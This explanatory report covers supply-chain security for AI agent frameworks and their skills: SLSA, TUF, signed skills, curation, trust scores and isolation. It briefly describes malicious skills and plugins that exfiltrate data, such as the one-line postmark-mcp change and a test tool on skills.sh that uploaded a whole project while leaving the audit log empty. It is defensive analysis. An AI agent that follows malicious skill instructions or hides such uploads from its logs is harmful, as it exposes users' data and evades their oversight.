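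The one warning sign was that both runs that published malware ended in failure, because a test failed after the packages were already out. Maintainers could have noticed within minutes if they had set an alert for releases from failed runs, but the usual verification tools don't check whether a run failed.

Developers on GitHub can reach level 3 by using a shared release process that someone else wrote, but they then have to trust whoever controls that process. Even at level 3, the service can correctly build a malicious program from malicious source code.

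SLSA (2025) therefore added a separate set of levels for how people write, review and manage source code. At source level 2, a project keeps a reliable history of its changes, and at level 3 it also enforces its technical rules continuously. These records could expose a change that skipped a required review. They would have been less useful against Jia Tan, who could approve changes to XZ Utils. However, building only from the public repository would have left out part of the backdoor.

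Independent rebuilding goes further by having someone else build the same source code on separate machines and compare the result with the official file. If the build is reproducible, meaning it gives the same file every time, a difference suggests tampering. An independent build of TanStack's packages would not have included the malicious code from the shared store.

### The Update Framework

The Update Framework, or TUF, is a set of rules for delivering updates safely even if an attacker steals some of the keys. It divides authority among four roles:

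- **Root** lists the keys that the other roles may use.
- **Targets** signs the list of files and their hashes.
- **Snapshot** signs a record of which lists belong together.
- **Timestamp** signs a short-lived notice that identifies the newest snapshot.

A thief with only the timestamp key can't add a malicious file. If an attacker blocks updates to keep a user on an old, vulnerable version, the user's software can detect this when the timestamp expires. For the most sensitive roles, a project can require several people to sign, such as three of five root key holders.

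When TUF's root keys change, the holders of both the old and the new keys must sign the new list of keys. A user's software can then follow an unbroken chain from the first list it received to the current one. But that first list usually comes with the installer, and TUF cannot verify that the installer was genuine. If the installer came from an impostor, the software will accept the impostor's updates as validly signed.

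### From commit to install, for an original and a fork

Suppose Alice maintains an agent framework in the repository alice/agent. Bob forks it to bob/agent and publishes his version under another package name. Both use every protection npm and GitHub offer.

| Step | Check on Alice's release | Check on Bob's release |
|---|---|---|
| A developer changes the code | The change followed Alice's review rules | The change followed Bob's review rules |
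| A server builds the package | The record names alice/agent | The record names bob/agent |
| The release process signs it | The certificate names Alice's process | The certificate names Bob's process |
| The process uploads it | npm recognises the process Alice chose | npm recognises the process Bob chose |
| A maintainer approves it | Alice approves after the malware scan | Bob approves after the malware scan |
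| A user installs it | The hash matches Alice's file | The hash matches Bob's file |
| The user updates it | The publisher is still Alice | The publisher is still Bob |

Every check succeeds for both. Bob may be rescuing an abandoned project, adding a sandbox or preparing to steal keys, and his records would look the same in each case.

The checks still prevent Bob from producing an attestation that names alice/agent unless he gets into Alice's release system. SLSA's *Build* advises comparing the repository in the record with the official one, partly to catch packages built from an unofficial fork. This works if the user knows that alice/agent is official, but a user who believes Bob's repository is official will compare the record with the wrong address and find a match. An older version of SLSA's *Verifying artifacts* says the standard doesn't cover attackers who trick people into choosing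 the wrong package.

For newcomers to ZeroClaw in mid-February 2026, signed releases from both repositories would have shown only that each account had published its own files.

### Why switching starts the process again

Most of these tools protect an existing relationship. An early draft of SLSA's *Verifying artifacts* describes how a registry could record the source repository of a package's first release, by trust on first use, and then require the publisher's permission to change it. Two people might have to approve the change, for example, or users might have to accept it, as they do when an SSH fingerprint changes. Bob then couldn't redirect Alice's package to his fork. But if he published the fork under a new name, the registry would record his repository at the first release and check later releases against it.

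A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a user has a 1% chance of choosing an impostor at each first contact, and that without any checks each update has a 0.1% chance of coming from an attacker. Assume also that the risks are independent and that signatures stop every false update, which is optimistic after TanStack. With 20 updates in total, the chance of at least one bad installation is:

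| User | Without signatures | With signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Stays with one project | 1 − 0.99 × 0.999^20 ≈ 3.0% | 1% |
| Tries four projects | 1 − 0.99^4 × 0.999^20 ≈ 5.8% | 1 − 0.99^4 ≈ 3.9% |

With these invented percentages, signatures remove about two-thirds of the risk for a user who stays with one fork, but only about a third for a user who switches. The pattern holds for any similar numbers because each switch adds a first contact that the signatures can't check.

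### What could link an old project to a new one

The strongest link is a signed handover, in which the old project's key holders sign a statement that names the new project and its keys. TUF does this when root keys change. OpenClaw could have used one when it changed its name twice in three days, so that people who already had the right key could ignore the hijacked accounts. A valid signature doesn't show that the new owner is honest, though. Dominic Tarr gave event-stream to right9ctrl willingly, so a signed statement from him would have been genuine.

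An ordinary announcement on the old project's page is easier to make and understand, but it is weaker because a thief who takes over the account can also post one. An announcement posted in several places that different people control is harder to fake.

Both of these depend on the old project's cooperation. A maintainer who is retiring may gladly recommend a rescue fork, but OpenClaw has little reason to vouch for Hermes Agent. Users who switch to a rival need a link from somewhere else:

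| Link | What it shows | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Verified domain | The publisher controls a particular web address | An impostor can register a convincing address first |
| Curated list | Someone examined and accepted the project | The reviewer can make a mistake, or the project can change later |
| Personal recommendation | Someone is willing to vouch for the project | The person may be fake, mistaken or dishonest |

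A verified domain is most useful if the user knew the address before hearing of the agent, as they might know a well-known university's address. A verified badge on zeroclaw.org would have proved only that the fork's supporters owned the domain.

With a curated list, the user decides once whether to trust the list's owner, then relies on that person's choices instead of judging each new source. This can reduce the risk considerably if the curator has more time and skill than the user, but one mistake, such as accepting AIR's test skill, affects everyone who uses the list.

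Personal recommendations work best when the user knows the person outside the project, because one stranger can post under several names.

### Signed skills and curated marketplaces

By the end of 2026, skill users had some of these protections, but few worked across agents. Li and colleagues report that no skill marketplace ties publication to a verified identity. ClawHub's plugin names show which account published a plugin, but not who is behind the account.

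Tool servers have somewhat better name checks. The official registry for the Model Context Protocol opened in preview in September 2025 and ties each server's name to a GitHub account or a web domain. Publishers must prove control of a domain before using it in a name. This would have made it harder to pose as Postmark there, although a developer could still have published a copy under their own name.

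NVIDIA has gone furthest with signed skills. In May 2026, it launched a catalogue in which each skill has a signature and a "skill card" that lists its owner, dependencies and known risks. The signature covers the skill's whole folder, so a user can detect a changed script as well as a changed SKILL.md. NVIDIA describes the signing as an experiment.

NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* states that a signature doesn't prove a skill is safe. NVIDIA's *Agent skill trust pipeline* separates scanning, evaluation and signing. Scanners look for danger, evaluators test whether the skill is useful, and the signature confirms that users received the version NVIDIA reviewed.

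Two details weaken the verification. NVIDIA tells users to download the certificate for checking signatures from the same GitHub repository as the skills, so an attacker who took over the repository could replace both. Only users who had already saved the original certificate would notice. NVIDIA's announcement also recommends a setting that ignores files added after signing, while its documentation recommends the strict setting for release checks. The strict setting is safer because an agent might read or run an added file.

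Companies can also run their own marketplaces. *The sorry state of skill distribution*, by the security company Trail of Bits, advises organisations to choose skills for their employees, pin exact versions and control who may update them. Trail of Bits publishes its own curated collection, and notes that Anthropic lets organisations manage plugins for some Claude users. A company can require its employees to use its list, but a person switching agents at home has to find a curator and decide whether to trust them.

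### A trust score for skills

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes SkillFortify, a tool that would combine several of these protections. It records each skill's version and hash in a lockfile, checks whether the skill's code stays within its declared permissions, and calculates a trust score. Bhardwaj leaves signing for a later version.

The score combines four ratings between 0 and 1:

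Trust = 0.3 × provenance + 0.3 × behaviour + 0.2 × community + 0.2 × history

SkillFortify combines four scores for each skill: provenance (the author's identity and signature), behaviour (the result of the code analysis), community (age, use and reviews) and history (past security problems). It then multiplies the result by the lowest score among the skill's dependencies, so a skill with a score of 0.8 that depends on one with 0.6 gets 0.48. The score also halves about every 69 days if the author publishes no update.

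This is a sensible way to make dependencies count, but it doesn't solve the problem of new forks. Suppose that Bob signs a harmless copy of a skill with a verified identity and a reproducible build. It has no users, and its history is clean because it has none. Its score is:

0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8

A score of 0.75 or higher falls in Bhardwaj's highest level, "formally verified". An unsigned copy from an anonymous author would score 0.5, enough for "community verified", even though nobody had used it. These results depend on giving a new skill full marks for history. If it gets none, the unsigned copy scores 0.3 and falls in the "signed" level. A registry using the score would need separate minimum requirements for each label.

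Bhardwaj also proves that, within the limits of the formal model, a skill that passes the analysis can't use resources beyond those it declares. The proof covers code and settings but not how a language model interprets written instructions. Liu and colleagues found most of the harmful content in real skills in such instructions. On a test set of 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills, SkillFortify raised no false alarms. Its published accuracy implies it caught 250 malicious skills and missed 20.

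### What the protections cost

Pinning keeps out malicious updates and security fixes alike. In late April and early May 2026, when OpenClaw published about 4.4 advisories a day, a user who waited a week before installing each release would have been missing the fixes for about 31 published flaws at any time:

4.4 × 7 ≈ 31

Not all of these flaws would have affected that user.

Waiting to install new releases can still help. npm can now refuse packages below a chosen age, which RedMonk describes as a response to attacks discovered within hours. A seven-day wait would have been long enough to avoid the Cline and MemTensor releases, but not event-stream, XZ Utils or the altered Paperclip skills. Users can make an exception for security fixes once they have confirmed them in the project's own advisories.

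Stricter approval rules have a similar drawback. Li and colleagues suggest tying a user's approval to the skill's hash, so that a changed version needs new approval. They warn that people who see too many prompts approve them all without reading. They therefore propose asking again only when a change exceeds a set threshold, but a very small change can be harmful, as with the single line in postmark-mcp.

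Curation favours established projects because curators have limited time and usually review the most requested skills. A good new fork may stay off the list because it has few users, and being off the list makes it harder to gain more. Bhardwaj's score has a related bias against finished software. A harmless skill that starts at 0.8 would fall below 0.5 after 47 days without an update.

Identity checks are hardest on maintainers who stay anonymous for good reason, such as fear of harassment, an employer or a government. Even signing can expose them, because Sigstore's public log permanently records the email address of anyone who signs with one. If they sign through a release process, the log shows the repository's name instead. They can then build a reputation under one stable identity, and users can check that it hasn't changed.

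### Isolation and limited keys

Even when signatures can't show which new project to trust, users can limit what a bad one can access. The most effective measure is to run a new agent on a separate computer, or in a virtual machine that contains no personal files or saved logins. A container also helps if the user shares with it only the folders the agent needs.

Users have to set a skill's limits in software that enforces them, because the skill's own list of permissions may be ignored. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code applies the optional field for allowed tools, while Anthropic's toolkit for building agents ignores it.

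Keys need limits too, because an agent in a perfect sandbox can still misuse an online account it has permission to enter. The table gives an example for someone trying a new fork:

| Access | Broad version | Limited version | What a thief gets from the limited version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | The user's main key | A separate key with a $20 monthly limit | Up to $20 of use a month |
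| GitHub | A token for every repository | A seven-day token for one test repository | That repository, for up to seven days |
| Email | The main mailbox | A new mailbox for the agent | Messages in the new mailbox |
| Files | The whole home folder | One working folder | The contents of that folder |

Short-lived tokens also limit the damage if nobody notices the theft. After a known infection, the user can discard the whole virtual machine before issuing new keys.

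Limits like these can matter more than a modest improvement in checking. With six new choices at a 1% risk each, the chance of at least one impostor was about 5.9%. If an impostor could take $5,000, the expected loss would be about $290. Halving the risk of each choice would reduce that loss to about $150, while limiting the possible theft to $200 would reduce it to about $12. These figures leave out harm that a refund can't undo, such as the theft of private messages.

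Isolation also can't protect the data an agent needs for its work. An email agent has to read email, so a malicious plugin inside it can copy the messages. Li and colleagues describe a test in which the security company Mitiga published a supposed testing tool on skills.sh. After four interactions, the tool sent a developer's entire project to an outside server, while the audit log stayed empty. Running the project in a container would not have stopped the upload unless the container blocked connections to unfamiliar servers.
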